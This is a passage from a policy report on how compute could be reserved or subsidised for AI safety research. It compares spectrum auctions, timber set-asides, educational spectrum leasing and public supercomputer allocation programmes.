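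The bidding credit also has to become a subsidy, because the company won't bid for its own chips. If the government offers $3 million for each block that goes to safety research, A can offer the company up to $6 million for the second block, and both gain from the deal. B can offer up to $5 million, which is too little to get the first block. The blocks are split the same way as in the auction, but now the public pays for it.

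A set-aside carries over to compute more directly. The law could require the company to release one block and let A and B bid for it. A would win and pay $2 million, just enough to beat B. Even if the company received that money, it would be $2 million worse off than if it had kept the block. The auction would decide which safety group got the compute, but it couldn't show whether one block was the right amount to set aside, because no capability team would be bidding.

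### Hours that expire and jobs that can wait

A spectrum licence lasts for years, so if the FCC sets too high a minimum price and nobody bids, it can try again next year without losing much. Unused GPU-hours are lost immediately. An auction that runs for several weeks, as some of the FCC's do, is fine for a year's supply of compute but too slow for next week's spare chips. A reserved pool also needs a rule for leftover hours, such as letting the company use any that no safety group has claimed by a deadline.

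Electricity is a better model than spectrum here. In *Could Compute Become a Commodity*, the blogger formvfunction calls power markets the closest analogue to compute, because users must consume electricity the moment it is produced. Grid operators buy some capacity years ahead and trade the rest close to the time of use. A safety pool could similarly sell most of its hours months ahead and keep some back for urgent work.

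The supply of compute also grows, while the supply of useful frequencies is nearly fixed. High prices can encourage companies to build more data centres within a year or two. A fixed amount of compute therefore becomes a smaller share of a company's fleet over time, as OpenAI's pledged compute did, so shorter terms suit compute better than they suit spectrum. Shorter terms mean more frequent auctions, which limit the damage from each mistake but give the same few companies more practice at signalling to one another.

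Chips differ in speed, memory and how well they are connected. Spectrum frequencies also differ, though less, so sellers let phone companies bid for a quantity of "generic" spectrum in a region and assign particular frequencies afterwards. Bidders for compute could ask for a quantity of H100-equivalents in the same way. This would work for thousands of small, separate experiments, but not for a large training run if the chips turned out to be in different data centres. The seller would therefore need a separate category for large connected clusters.

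Many computing jobs can wait, which makes a reservation cheaper. Suppose the company's second block is worth $4 million to it this month, while it prepares a product launch, but only $2.5 million next month. If A can bid for either month, its $3 million bid wins next month's block without a credit. Outside testers who have only a week before a model's release can't wait, so they need priority access to part of the pool.

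Coase's advice to let owners resell needs a limit. With the credit, A pays $2 million for a block worth $3 million to it, but the company would pay up to $4 million for the same block. By reselling, A could raise its profit from $1 million to $2 million, and the public would have paid for safety research that never took place. Allowing resale only to other safety groups would avoid this problem and still help a group whose project finished early.

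Cash bids are a poor guide to value when bidders have very different amounts of money. Suppose A's project is worth $3 million but A has only $1 million. Even with the credit, its bid would only tie with the company's bid for a second block, and B would win with $2 million. B would also win under a one-block set-aside. Phone companies can borrow against the revenue they expect from a licence, but a nonprofit that publishes its results has no such revenue. One solution is to give each group an equal budget of artificial money that it can spend only on compute.

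### Google's internal auction

*Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment in which Google's own engineers bid artificial money for computing resources. Google had previously divided its computers among teams by quota at fixed prices, and some clusters were overcrowded while others had room to spare. For the experiment, it gave each team "budget dollars" and ran six auctions over several months. A typical auction had about 100 bidders and 100 kinds of resource, such as processors, memory or disk in a particular cluster.

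Teams bid for bundles, because processors are little use without memory and disk in the same place. A team could list several bundles that suited it equally well, perhaps in different clusters, and state the most it would pay for any of them. Software ran the bidding rounds for the teams. In each round, it raised the price of every resource in short supply, switched each team to its cheapest acceptable bundle, and dropped any team whose limit was below that bundle's price. The rounds stopped when demand no longer exceeded supply, and the whole calculation took a few minutes.

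Stokely and colleagues rejected Vickrey pricing because finding the best combination of so many package bids takes too much computation, and because winners can pay different amounts for the same thing. In the two-block example with a credit, the company pays $5 million and A pays $2 million for identical blocks. Google wanted one public price per unit so that teams could see where computing was scarce. Its simpler method finds prices that balance supply and demand, but it doesn't guarantee the most valuable allocation.

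Google set starting prices by multiplying the cost of each resource by a factor that rose with how heavily teams were using it. Most winning bids were for space in the emptier clusters, and most offers to sell came from the crowded ones. Some teams paid large premiums to stay where they were, presumably because moving their software would have cost even more. Google's managers couldn't easily have identified these teams themselves.

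The teams quickly learned to bid closer to the final price, and the typical gap between a winner's bid and that price fell from 0.9 percent to 0.1 percent over three auctions. They also learned to buy in one auction and resell at a profit in another, which led Google to tighten its budgeting and discourage hoarding. The share of trades that went through varied from 50 to 88 percent.

This is good evidence that an auction can move computing work to where there is room for it. It is weaker evidence that the most valuable work won, since Stokely and colleagues did not measure the work's value and had no comparison group. The teams' budgets also determined much of the outcome. A frontier company could use the same system to divide its chips between safety and capability research, but the safety teams would get only what their share of the budget dollars could buy.

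Shneidman, Ng and colleagues observed in *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems* that new projects to create markets for computing resources appeared every few years and none caught on. Two auctions that did run on shared research computers show one reason. According to *Practical Market-Based Resource Allocation*, some users couldn't or wouldn't accept the uncertainty of bidding, so the operators added a higher "buy it now" price that guaranteed the computing time. A computing pool for safety research would probably need a similar option for researchers with fixed deadlines.

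### The market in 2026

Private sellers now auction time on AI chips. In the summer of 2026, the start-up Computable took bids for weekly use of H100 machines between August and the following January. According to Computable's *Buy GPU hours for the exact weeks you need* (2026), each bidder stated how many machines it wanted, for which weeks, and at what price. The bids were sealed, and winners paid what they had bid. Computable also offers to buy back hours that customers don't need.

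Bidding by the week works well for computing hours that are lost if unused and for jobs that can wait. The pricing rule is less helpful to newcomers. Under it, the company in the two-block example could win both blocks by bidding just over $3 million for each, if it guessed A's bid correctly. If it guessed too low, A would win a block that the company valued more than A did. An experienced buyer will guess better than a small research group bidding for the first time.

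Exchanges have also been trying to launch compute futures, which are contracts that fix a price now for a later date. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for a better financial market for compute to help start-ups and academics get access, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Great Question. Let's Break It Down* (2026). CME Group, a large US exchange operator, planned to list futures on rental prices for Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips from October 5, 2026, according to Dina's *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* (2026).

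The US futures regulator, the CFTC, asked for public comment in August, and *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* (Campbell) reported that CME wouldn't have approval in time. CME's chief executive complained about the long review when the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*). In mid-November, other exchanges, including Nodal and Architect, were still seeking approval (Srinivasan, 2026, *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures*).

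Each CME contract would cover 730 GPU-hours, or one chip for a month, and would settle in cash, according to EconoTimes' *Hyperbolic CEO Proposes Market for Reselling Unused GPU Capacity* (2026). A safety group that planned to use 73,000 GPU-hours could buy 100 contracts at $2 an hour. If the rental price rose to $2.60, the contracts would pay $43,800, the extra cost of renting the chips. Prices vary with chip type, location and contract terms, according to Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5*, so the payment would match the extra cost less closely if the group used chips different from those the contract covers. Because the contracts pay only cash, the group would still have to find someone willing to rent it the chips.

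## What happened when governments set resources aside?

Governments have used set-asides and bidding credits for decades to allocate timber and radio spectrum, usually to help small firms compete with large ones. In a few cases they reserved part of a resource for education, which is closer to reserving compute for safety research.

### A discount that raised money

In the autumn of 1994, a few months after its first auction, the FCC sold more paging licences. Firms owned by women or members of minorities got large bidding credits and could pay in instalments. Ayres and Cramton calculate in *Deficit Reduction Through Diversity* that these preferences increased the government's revenue by $45 million. As in the two-block example, established companies had to bid more to beat the favoured firms, and the extra money exceeded the cost of the preferences.

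Ayres and Cramton also compare the sale with one held that summer, when the preferences were much smaller. The autumn auction brought in 5 percent, or $15 million, more for similar licences, net of subsidies. This is weaker evidence, because bidders' expectations may have changed between the two sales. According to a Clinton-era White House review, FCC officials also believed the programme had raised revenue, but they were judging their own work. None of this evidence shows whether the favoured firms went on to run good paging services.

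### The C block

In 1996 the FCC went further with the C block, a group of mobile-phone licences that only smaller companies could bid for. According to the FCC, 90 bidders won 493 licences and could pay 90 percent of the price over ten years. The government was in effect lending new companies most of the money for their licences.

The loans encouraged reckless bids. Suppose a licence is equally likely to turn out to be worth $150 million or $60 million, for an average of $105 million. A company with no other assets puts down 10 percent and plans to go bankrupt if the licence proves to be worth less than the remaining debt. Ignoring interest, it can bid up to $136 million and still expect to break even, because its gain in the good case (150 − 136 = $14 million) about equals the deposit it loses in the bad one. A careful company that intends to pay whatever happens can't bid more than $105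 million without expecting a loss, so it is outbid.

The largest winner, NextWave, bid $4.7 billion and declared bankruptcy in 1998. The FCC treated the licences as automatically cancelled, and at the end of 2000 large carriers bid about $16 billion for them, according to eWeek's *Supreme Court Rules in Favor of NextWave*. An appeals court then ruled that the FCC had no right to cancel the licences. The Supreme Court agreed by eight votes to one in January 2003, because bankruptcy law restricts a government agency's power to revoke a licence for non-payment (American Bankruptcy Institute's *High Court Rebukes FCC in NextWave*).

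The dispute ended in 2004. NextWave sold some licences to Cingular, a large carrier, for $1.4 billion, and the FCC kept about half of the money. Phone Scoop's *NextWave Spectrum Saga Draws To A Close* (2004) reported that NextWave returned 72 percent of its spectrum in a settlement that April. The FCC (2004) expected to recover at least $4 billion in all, but most of the spectrum had been tied up in litigation since 1998. Of the 658 licences then in the block, 411 were still unused in autumn 2004, according to *Back to The Future*, a summary by the campaign group Digital Liberty of a 2005 Congressional Budget Office study.

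The loans probably did more of this damage than the set-aside. If the winners had had to pay in full upfront, they would have needed to persuade banks or investors that their plans made sense, and a failed company would have owed the FCC nothing. But the two policies are hard to separate completely. The set-aside kept out the companies with the most cash, and the FCC offered the loans because the others had so little.

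### DISH and its two partners

By 2014 the FCC had stopped lending to bidders and relied on credits, which were discounts on winning bids. In an auction that ran into early 2015, companies with average annual revenue of $15 million or less got 25 percent off. Two firms that claimed the discount, Northstar Wireless and SNR Wireless, won 43.5 percent of the licences with bids totalling $13.3 billion. Judge Millett (2022) recounts in *Northstar Wireless, LLC and SNR Wireless LicenseCo, LLC v. Federal Communications Commission* that both firms were formed just in time to apply and had virtually no revenue. DISH, a telecommunications company with annual revenue of more than $13 billion, owned 85 percent of each and financed about 98 percent of their winning bids.

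Two partners of one large company claimed small-business credits that would have been worth $3.3 billion. Ford and Stern (2015), in *Ugly is Only Skin Deep*, put the credits for the whole auction at $3.6 billion, so the two partners had claimed about nine tenths of the total.

In August 2015 the FCC refused them the credits because DISH controlled both firms in practice. DISH was to build and run their networks. Neither firm could pay an employee more than $200,000 a year without DISH's permission, and the two had coordinated their bids with DISH instead of competing. The exit terms were the clearest evidence of DISH's control. DISH could stop the managers from selling their stakes to anyone else for ten years. After five years, each firm had a single 30-day window in which it could sell itself to DISH at a guaranteed profit. If a firm did not sell then, it would owe billions of dollars within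 two years and have almost nothing to pay with.

The two firms had some reason to feel badly treated. FCC staff had earlier granted credits to small businesses under "extensive supervision" by their investors. The FCC judged control case by case and only after the auction, when bidders that failed the test were already bound to pay the full price. In 2017 an appeals court upheld the finding of control but said the FCC should have let the firms try to fix their contracts. They revised the contracts, the FCC refused them the credits again, and in 2022 the court upheld the refusal. Light Reading's *Dish loses appeal for AWS-3 spectrum licenses* quotes DISH's complaint that the FCC had treated it differently from other investors with small partners in the same auction.

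Northstar and SNR paid full price for some licences and defaulted on 197 others, worth around $3.3 billion. Those lay unused for more than a decade, according to TelecomLead's *FCC AWS-3 Spectrum Auction Raises Over $3.5 bn*. In June 2026 the FCC resold them with a few others for $3.57 billion. The three largest carriers won 194 of the 200 licences (Broadband Breakfast, *Verizon Accounts for 88 Percent of AWS-3 Auction Spending*, 2026). Small and rural bidders claimed only about $540,000 in credits in total, based on totals in the FCC's *Auction of Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Licenses Closes* (2026).

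The think tank ITIF (2015) argued for ending the credits, partly because companies had been exploiting loopholes in the FCC's small-business rules since the C block. A narrower fix is to limit how much one bidder can gain, because a 25 percent discount on billions of dollars of spectrum justifies heavy spending on lawyers to qualify for it. The FCC's rules for 2026 allowed it to cap a bidder's total discount, which makes a front company less profitable even when nobody detects it.

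### Canada's new carriers

Canada wanted more competition for its three national mobile carriers. In 2008 it auctioned 105 megahertz of spectrum and set aside 40 of them for other bidders. The sale raised C$4.25 billion. Hyndman and Parmeter (2011), in *Efficiency or Competition?*, estimate that revenue would have been about 10 percent higher, or roughly C$425 million, without the set-aside.

Such estimates depend on a model of how companies bid, because nobody can rerun the auction under other rules. But fairly simple models can work well. *Beyond Revenue and Welfare* (2025) assumes that in each round a company asks for whatever suits it best at current prices, and that assumption was enough to predict the outcome of Canada's 2023 auction of a different band.

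Dippon, in a report for TELUS, one of the excluded carriers, found that the 2008 revenue was 138 percent above the average prediction. Dippon attributes this mainly to arbitrage, since the set-aside let companies buy reserved spectrum cheaply in the hope of profiting from it later. Scarcity may also have raised revenue, because the big carriers had to compete for the remaining spectrum. High revenue is compatible with Hyndman and Parmeter's result, because an auction can beat every forecast and still raise less than it would have under other rules.

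The policy was meant to increase competition, so what happened to the newcomers matters more than the revenue. Crandall and Ingraham, in *The Adverse Economic Effects of Spectrum Set-Asides*, predicted before the auction that the policy was more likely to attract companies that couldn't survive than to create a lasting Canadian rival. They were right about some of the buyers. Mobilicity built a network, ran out of money, and in 2015 became part of Rogers, one of the three incumbents. The cable company Shaw bought reserved licences, never built a network with them, and sold them to Rogers after a five-year ban on such sales expired.

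Other buyers did better, including Wind Mobile, which survived under a series of owners. Since 2023 it has belonged to Quebecor, whose subsidiary Vidéotron had also bought reserved licences in 2008. Canada used a set-aside again in 2021, and Vidéotron bought spectrum well outside its home province of Quebec. Canada now has a fourth large carrier that grew partly out of the set-asides, but it took about 15 years.

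Many Canadian observers still think the set-asides cost too much. *Spectrum set-asides*, a post on a telecoms industry blog, quotes a verdict that the policy "failed dismally at inducing new competition" and cites a 2023 paper by Kent Fellows and Jeffrey Church that found a substantial opportunity cost. That verdict seems too harsh given Vidéotron's growth, but nobody can say how much of it would have happened anyway.

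### Timber and the two tools compared

Spectrum auctions are few and each is different, which makes it hard to compare a set-aside with a credit. Timber sales are far more numerous. *Set-Asides and Subsidies in Auctions* (Athey, Coey and Levin, 2013) examines 1,330 sales in which the US Forest Service auctioned the right to cut trees in California between 1982 and 1989. In 163 of them, only firms with no more than 500 employees could bid, with few exceptions. The reserved tracts were broadly similar to the others.

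The Forest Service didn't offer discounts, so Athey and colleagues simulated them. They used bids from unrestricted sales to estimate what timber was worth to small logging companies and to large mills. They also estimated what it cost a firm to inspect a tract and prepare a bid, which was about $16,000 in the median sale. In their model, a firm takes part only if it expects to earn that cost back. They tested the model by predicting the results of the reserved sales, which they hadn't used to build it. The predicted number of bidders was within 5 percent of the actual number, and the predicted price was within 2 percent of the actual price.

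On the tracts that the Forest Service reserved for small firms, the set-aside reduced revenue by about 5 percent and efficiency by 17 percent. Efficiency here means the value of the timber to the winning bidder minus the cost of taking part. Revenue did not fall further because more small firms took part when the mills were excluded, an average of 4.7 per reserved sale compared with 2.6 if the same sale had been open to all. Without these additional firms, revenue would have fallen by 30 percent and efficiency by 28 percent.

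Athey and colleagues then replaced the set-asides with a discount for small firms in every sale. With a discount rate of α, a small firm that bids *b* pays only *b* / (1 + α). In an auction with rising prices, it beats a mill when

(1 + α) × small firm's value > mill's value

The results for all 1,330 sales were as follows, with money in dollars per thousand board feet, the standard measure of timber:

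| Policy | Sales won by small firms | Price | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference | 53.2% | $98.3 | $119.3 |
| Actual set-asides | 59.6% | $97.7 | $116.6 |
| Smallest sales set aside | 68.7% | $97.5 | $113.1 |
| Set-asides chosen to do least harm | 58.9% | $98.7 | $118.7 |
| 6 percent subsidy | 59.6% | $101.9 | $119.1 |
| 20 percent subsidy | 70.8% | $106.4 | $117.6 |

A 6 percent subsidy would get small firms as many sales as the real policy did, raise prices by 4 percent and lose almost no efficiency. The loss is small because the subsidy lets a small firm beat a mill only when they value the tract almost equally. For example, a small firm that values a tract at $96,000 can beat a mill that values it at $100,000, and society loses $4,000. The small firm can't beat a mill that values the tract at $150,000, but a set-aside would exclude that mill too, and society would lose $54,000.

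The paper also uses an invented example to show how the cost of bidding can matter. A large firm values a tract at between $0 and $30, two small firms each value it at between $0 and $10, and preparing a bid costs 75 cents. If anyone may bid, the small firms expect to lose and stay away, so the large firm wins and pays nothing for the tract. Excluding the large firm brings both small firms in and raises the expected price to $3.33, but efficiency falls by $9.08. If a small firm instead wins whenever its bid is at least a third of the large firm's, all three take part, the expected price is $8.33, and efficiency falls by only $4.

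Subsidies for small bidders can cost the government money. Athey and colleagues cite two studies of California highway contracts, where the state pays the winning bidder and gives small firms a preference. The preference raised the state's costs by 3.8 percent in one study and by less than 1 percent in the other. Large firms there had little cost advantage, so helping their rivals put less pressure on them to lower their bids.

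A well-chosen set-aside was nearly as efficient as the subsidy. It reserved the tracts where excluding the mills did the least harm for each unit of timber that small firms gained. For compute, the equivalent would be to reserve the hours and clusters that matter least to companies' other work. Picking them by a crude rule can backfire, as setting aside all the smallest sales did in the model.

These losses count only what the timber was worth to the bidders, not any benefit to the public from having small logging firms. Public benefit is the main reason to reserve compute for safety research, so the 17 percent loss does not indicate the overall loss from a safety set-aside. The comparison between set-asides and subsidies is more useful, because both can be judged on how much value is lost in giving the favoured group the same amount.

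A subsidy doesn't guarantee small firms any timber, but their wins and losses averaged out over 1,330 sales, so they were very unlikely to end up with less than the set-asides had guaranteed them. Athey and colleagues note that the guarantee could matter much more in a one-off sale, such as a spectrum auction.

### The schools that became landlords

The longest-running spectrum reservation for a public purpose reviewed here began in 1963, when the FCC set aside a group of US channels for schools and universities to broadcast lessons. A school district could send a recorded lecture from a central office to classrooms across town. But few schools had the money or skill to run such a service, and much of the spectrum went unused.

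In 1983 the FCC let the schools lease spare capacity to commercial companies. A school had to keep at least 5 percent of its capacity for education and use each channel for teaching at least 20 hours a week, according to the FCC's *Transforming the 2.5 GHz Band* (2018). Companies used the rest first for commercial television and later for mobile internet. In the Federal Register's *Transforming the 2.5 GHz Band* (2019), the FCC counted 2,087 active leases and 2,193 licences. Only a handful of the licence holders had built their own networks or still used the spectrum in a way that required a dedicated band. The phone company Sprint and its affiliates were the main lessees, according to CommLawBlog.

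Meanwhile, the FCC had stopped admitting new schools to the reservation. It suspended applications in 1993, and the last regular chance to apply for a licence was in 1995. On any given channel, about half of the country's area had no educational licence, and the spectrum there was mostly unused.

In July 2019 the FCC voted on party lines to end the reservation, which let anyone hold the licences and let schools sell them. The Republican majority argued that a school with an ordinary internet connection no longer needed its own spectrum. Next TV's *FCC Votes to Sunset EBS Band Designation* reported that the Democrats thought the FCC was abandoning an educational mission and wanted to use the band to help pupils without internet at home. Katherine Messier, founder of the nonprofit Mobile Beacon, told Roll Call that the band would end up "fully commercialized" (*Airwaves reserved for educational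 purposes may go to 5G*, 2019). Mobile Beacon provides internet access through a lease with Sprint.

Three years later, the FCC auctioned the idle areas. Winning bids totalled $428 million, though forecasts had been as high as $3 billion, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *FCC Auction 108 (2.5 GHz) ends with total proceeds &lt;&lt; than expected* (2022). TLP's *FCC Announces Winning Bidders of 2.5 GHz Auction* (2022) records that T-Mobile, which had merged with Sprint in 2020, won 7,156 of the 7,872 licences. Decades of leasing to one company had helped give T-Mobile the surrounding spectrum, which it already used for its 5G network, so the gaps were worth more to it than to anyone else. As in the timber example with one large firm, rivals had little reason to push up the price.

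### Was leasing a mistake?

Leasing did a lot of good. Before 1983 most of the channels benefited nobody, and afterwards they carried television and then mobile internet for millions of people. Schools got money or devices in return. Some nonprofits used their leases to provide internet access, which by then probably did more for education than broadcasting recorded lectures. A ban on leasing would have kept the spectrum formally reserved for its original purpose but left most of it idle.

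But leasing also meant that a school that leased out 95 percent of its capacity was mainly getting income from the phone company, with little educational use of the spectrum. If income was the aim, the government could have auctioned the spectrum and given the proceeds to all schools. Instead, the money went to schools that had applied by 1995, and those in the half of the country that wasn't covered got nothing.

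The FCC also had little control over how licence holders spent the income. *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr* (2019) alleges that some national nonprofits spent proceeds on political campaigns and a farm, or kept millions for themselves. The FCC told its staff to review the licence holders. Carr's allegations concern national organisations and don't show how a typical school district used its rent.

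Suppose a safety nonprofit receives a million GPU-hours worth $2 each and leases 95 percent of them back to the company that supplied them. It then has $1.9 million and 50,000 hours. If the nonprofit is short of researchers, that could be much better than a million hours it can't use. But the company has recovered nearly all its chips and can use them for capability research. The reservation has become a tax on the company to fund safety research, which may still be worthwhile but doesn't slow capability research. Requiring the company to use the leased hours only to serve customers wouldn't change this, because it could move other chips from serving customers to capability research.

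### Channels on someone else's satellite

US satellite television is a closer legal model for frontier chips than the schools' channels, because those channels were public spectrum, while the chips belong to AI companies or the firms they rent from. Under a 1992 law, satellite broadcasters must reserve between 4 and 7 percent of their channel capacity for non-commercial educational or informational programmes, and the FCC set the share at 4 percent. Broadcasters can't control the content of these programmes and can charge their makers no more than half the direct cost of carrying them. They may use the reserved capacity themselves until someone eligible wants it.

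Each of these terms would make sense for compute. A percentage grows with the company's capacity, unlike OpenAI's 2023 pledge. Outside users choose their own work. The company can use any reserved hours that nobody claims, so they don't go to waste, but this gives it a reason to discourage applicants. The satellite rule is better evidence that such a law can be written than that a large set-aside would work, because carrying one more channel is a much smaller burden than handing over a quarter of a computing fleet.

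### What would have to be true for compute

A set-aside or credit works well only if the favoured bidders compete with one another, or at least with the companies. Small logging firms competed, as did the favoured bidders for paging licences in 1994. Many safety groups could use a few dozen chips, so small blocks of compute could attract similar competition. Very few groups outside the frontier companies could use 10,000 linked chips, so a set-aside of that size might have only one serious applicant. An auction would then do little more than sell the block at the minimum price.

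The winners must also be able to use what they win. NextWave couldn't pay for its licences, and most schools couldn't run a broadcasting service. Compute carries the same risk, because many safety groups are short of skilled people, but a mistake would be quicker to correct than in spectrum. A pool could release computing time month by month and stop when a group left its hours unused. It should also take back unused hours automatically, because chips would lose much more of their value than spectrum during a six-year lawsuit.

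Eligibility rules worked best when officials could check them easily. Officials can simply count a logging firm's employees, but the FCC spent seven years in dispute with DISH's partners over who controlled them. A compute scheme could require safety groups to show their funding, contracts and management before they receive any computing hours. Officials would also need to find out who chooses the experiments and who could shut the group down, because a laboratory could control a nonprofit without owning it. Even a strict test of independence has limits, since the schools were genuine and still leased out most of their channels.

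So what the compute is used for matters at least as much as who uses it. The Forest Service required small firms to process most of the timber themselves or resell it to other small businesses. Canada's five-year ban on sales to the incumbents only delayed Shaw's sale to Rogers. A ban on reselling compute could last until the allocated hours are used up, and it would be easier to enforce in one respect, because the company running the chips can tie each job to a named account. But it couldn't stop a safety group from running someone else's experiments under its own name.

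If those conditions held, the timber results would favour a credit, paid as a subsidy, for small, frequent allocations, where a group that loses one week can bid again the next. A set-aside suits work that losing a single bid would ruin, such as outside testing of a model just before its release.

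## How do public programmes share out supercomputer time?

Governments have given scientists free supercomputer time for decades, mostly by asking experts to judge written proposals. These programmes resemble a reserved pool more closely than spectrum or timber sales do, because they hand out computing time itself, mostly to researchers who could not outbid a technology company.

### The first split

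The US Department of Energy runs two of the world's fastest supercomputers, Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and Aurora at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. The department divides their time among three programmes before any researcher applies (INCITE, 2024). The INCITE programme gets up to 60 percent for an annual competition open to researchers anywhere in the world. The ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC) gets 30 percent for risky projects that serve the department's own mission, such as energy research. The laboratory directors can award up to 10 percent at any time of year.

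Because of this split, a project that matters to the department doesn't have to compete with the best proposals in fields such as astrophysics. A team that needs a few thousand hours to test its code can ask a director for them and start without waiting for the annual round. If the government wanted to reserve some of this time for AI safety, it could name safety as an ALCC priority and leave the open competition unchanged.

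In July 2025 the Department of Energy (2025) announced ALCC awards of more than 38 million node-hours to 56 projects. A node is one of the thousands of linked computers that make up a supercomputer. Each node has four graphics processors on the Frontier supercomputer and six on Aurora. In an earlier round, the DOE Office of Science's *ALCC Allocation Request Cap* limited each project's request to a quarter of the hours available on a machine.

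### One application from start to finish

Suppose a university team wants a million node-hours on Aurora to study how deception develops as language models grow. It could apply to INCITE, which took proposals for 2027 from April 8 to June 15, 2026. Strong proposals include results from test runs showing that the software works well on many nodes at once, so at least two months before the deadline, the team should apply to a laboratory director for time to do those runs.

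The proposal has a 15-page narrative and a table that lists the node-hours for each milestone. Technical staff from both laboratories check whether the team is ready to use the machine efficiently. Separately, one primary and two secondary reviewers assess the science, and a panel of experts in the field meets to discuss and rank the proposals. The expected impact of the research counts most.

Bykov (2025), in *OLCF User Meeting*, warned applicants that reviewers also ask whether the work could be done on a smaller computer. This would rule out a lot of safety research, because even an excellent experiment on a small open model may not need one of the fastest machines in the world.

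A committee of laboratory managers then chooses the winners, and may cut their hours to fit in more projects. Bykov reports that applicants for 2025 asked for about 2.4 times the time available on Frontier and Aurora. INCITE judged about 134 of the 146 proposals (92 percent) good enough but had room for 81, so around 53 good proposals got nothing. A similar share won time for 2026, 75 of 143, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (2026).

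The figure of 2.4 may overstate the shortage, because applicants who expect a cut have a reason to ask for more than they need. But it leaves out researchers who did not apply because they thought their chances were too poor.

INCITE planned to announce the 2027 winners in November and give them access from January, about six and a half months after the deadline for proposals. That delay is tolerable in astrophysics but a bigger problem in AI. A company whose compute quadruples every year would more than double it in that time, and a team's proposal might describe a model that nobody uses any more.

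Each winning project gets a consultant, usually with a doctorate, who supports four or five projects and helps with the software. This help could matter as much as the node-hours to a safety group with no supercomputing experience. Teams must report their progress every quarter. Those with multi-year awards must also apply for renewal each year, and reviewers can refuse if a team has missed its milestones or changed its aims.

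### Losing unused hours

INCITE keeps no time in reserve after making its awards, so hours that a team doesn't use could have gone to a rejected team. Both US programmes therefore take back some unused time during the year. The table combines the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Pullback Policy* for INCITE with the ALCC rules for 2026–27 from the DOE Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information*.

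| Time since the award began | Share of hours used | INCITE at Argonne takes back | ALCC takes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four months | 15 to 25% | Nothing | 15% of the unused hours |
| Four months | 10 to 15% | Up to 15% | 15% |
| Four months | Under 10% | Up to 30% | 25% |
| Eight months | 33 to 50% | Up to 33% | 25% |
| Eight months | 25 to 33% | Up to 50% | 25% |
| Eight months | 10 to 25% | Up to 50% | 50% |
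| Eight months | Under 10% | Up to 75% | 50% |

If the team with a million node-hours had used 80,000 by May 1, Argonne could take back 276,000 of the remaining 920,000. The rule is lenient, since a team working at a steady pace would have used 333,000 by then. Researchers often start slowly while they fix their software, and Argonne discusses each case with the team before cutting its hours.

DiRAC, a British computing service for physicists and astronomers, is stricter. Its credits expire every quarter, and it reviews small projects that use less than 50 percent of their allocation and large ones that use less than 80 percent. These details come from *FAIR-Compute* (Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), a study of how Britain allocates research computing, based partly on interviews with seven organisations that run or fund it.

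Expiry rules stop teams from hoarding hours, but they can also encourage waste. A team about to lose 276,000 node-hours can avoid losing some of them by running experiments it doesn't much care about. Zachariadis and colleagues note a related problem, that most centres charge for the chips a job reserves, whether or not the job fully uses them. A pool could reduce the temptation to waste hours by letting groups return them early and get them back later in the year.

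### Credits for small requests

Bykov puts the average INCITE award at several million dollars, and a full INCITE-style review makes sense for awards of that size, but much less for a student who wants a few chips for a month. Zachariadis and colleagues found that the main limit on allocation in Britain was the labour of reviewing proposals rather than the hardware.

ACCESS, a programme that gives US researchers time on computers at many universities and research centres, deals with this by matching the paperwork to the request. ACCESS's *Project Types* lists four levels:

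| Level | Most credits | Proposal | Review | When to apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 400,000 | Short overview | Eligibility check | Any time |
| Discover | 1.5 million | 1 page | Eligibility check | Any time |
| Accelerate | 3 million | Up to 3 pages | Expert panel | Any time |
| Maximize | No fixed limit | Up to 10 pages | Expert panel | Every six months |

Researchers exchange credits for time on the machine they want. The rates depend on how fast each machine runs test programs, so an hour on a faster chip takes more credits. A reserved pool spread over several companies' clusters would need a similar system.

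Shortages are much milder at ACCESS than at INCITE. In one Maximize round, ACCESS awarded 90 projects more than 4 million GPU-hours and nearly 1.6 billion hours on ordinary processors, and the average project got 90 percent of what it requested. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) met 84 percent of requests for ordinary processors that year. These averages may hide a shortage of AI chips, since most of the hours are on ordinary processors.

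The future of ACCESS is uncertain. The agenda for ACCESS's February *RP Forum Meeting* (2026) included whether the centres had the guidance they needed for April 2027 and what would happen if the project ended without a successor.

### The national AI pools

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024. It combines time on US government supercomputers with chips, cloud credits and model access donated by companies. There is no single figure for its size, but the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which leads the programme, says one donor, the cloud company Voltage Park, promised a million hours on H100 chips. That equals about 114 chips running continuously for a year.

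The NAIRR pilot, which could have ended in January 2026, is becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure, Government Executive (2026) reported in September. NSF has chosen supercomputing centres in San Diego and Texas to run it, and says the programme has supported more than 800 research projects so far. The award is $35 million over five years, with a monthly allocation cycle, according to Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026). That $7 million a year can pay for coordination, training and an application website, but most of the chips will have to come from other budgets and from donors.

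Britain's AI Research Resource is built mostly around one machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips. The government plans to expand the resource at least twentyfold by 2030 (*AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*). First-time users can get up to 10,000 GPU-hours for three months on Isambard-AI or a newer machine, Zenith (UKRI, *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*).

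For larger projects, the *AI open access call* of 2026 offered up to 8 million GPU-hours in awards of 50,000 to 1.4 million, enough for 160 of the smallest awards or five of the largest. Applicants had to review up to five of each other's proposals, and a partial lottery helped settle close cases. The call closed on July 17, and the first projects could start on August 24. Britain can pause a project's access if it needs the machine for urgent national work.

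By late 2025, the European Union had selected 19 AI Factories, which are centres built around supercomputers, with staff who help users. They mainly serve start-ups and small companies. Small requests for computing time get a quick check, while larger ones go to expert reviewers.

California has only a plan for a public computing cluster, called CalCompute. Its 2025 AI law, SB 53, provides for a group to design the cluster and report by January 1, 2027, but only if the legislature funds the work.

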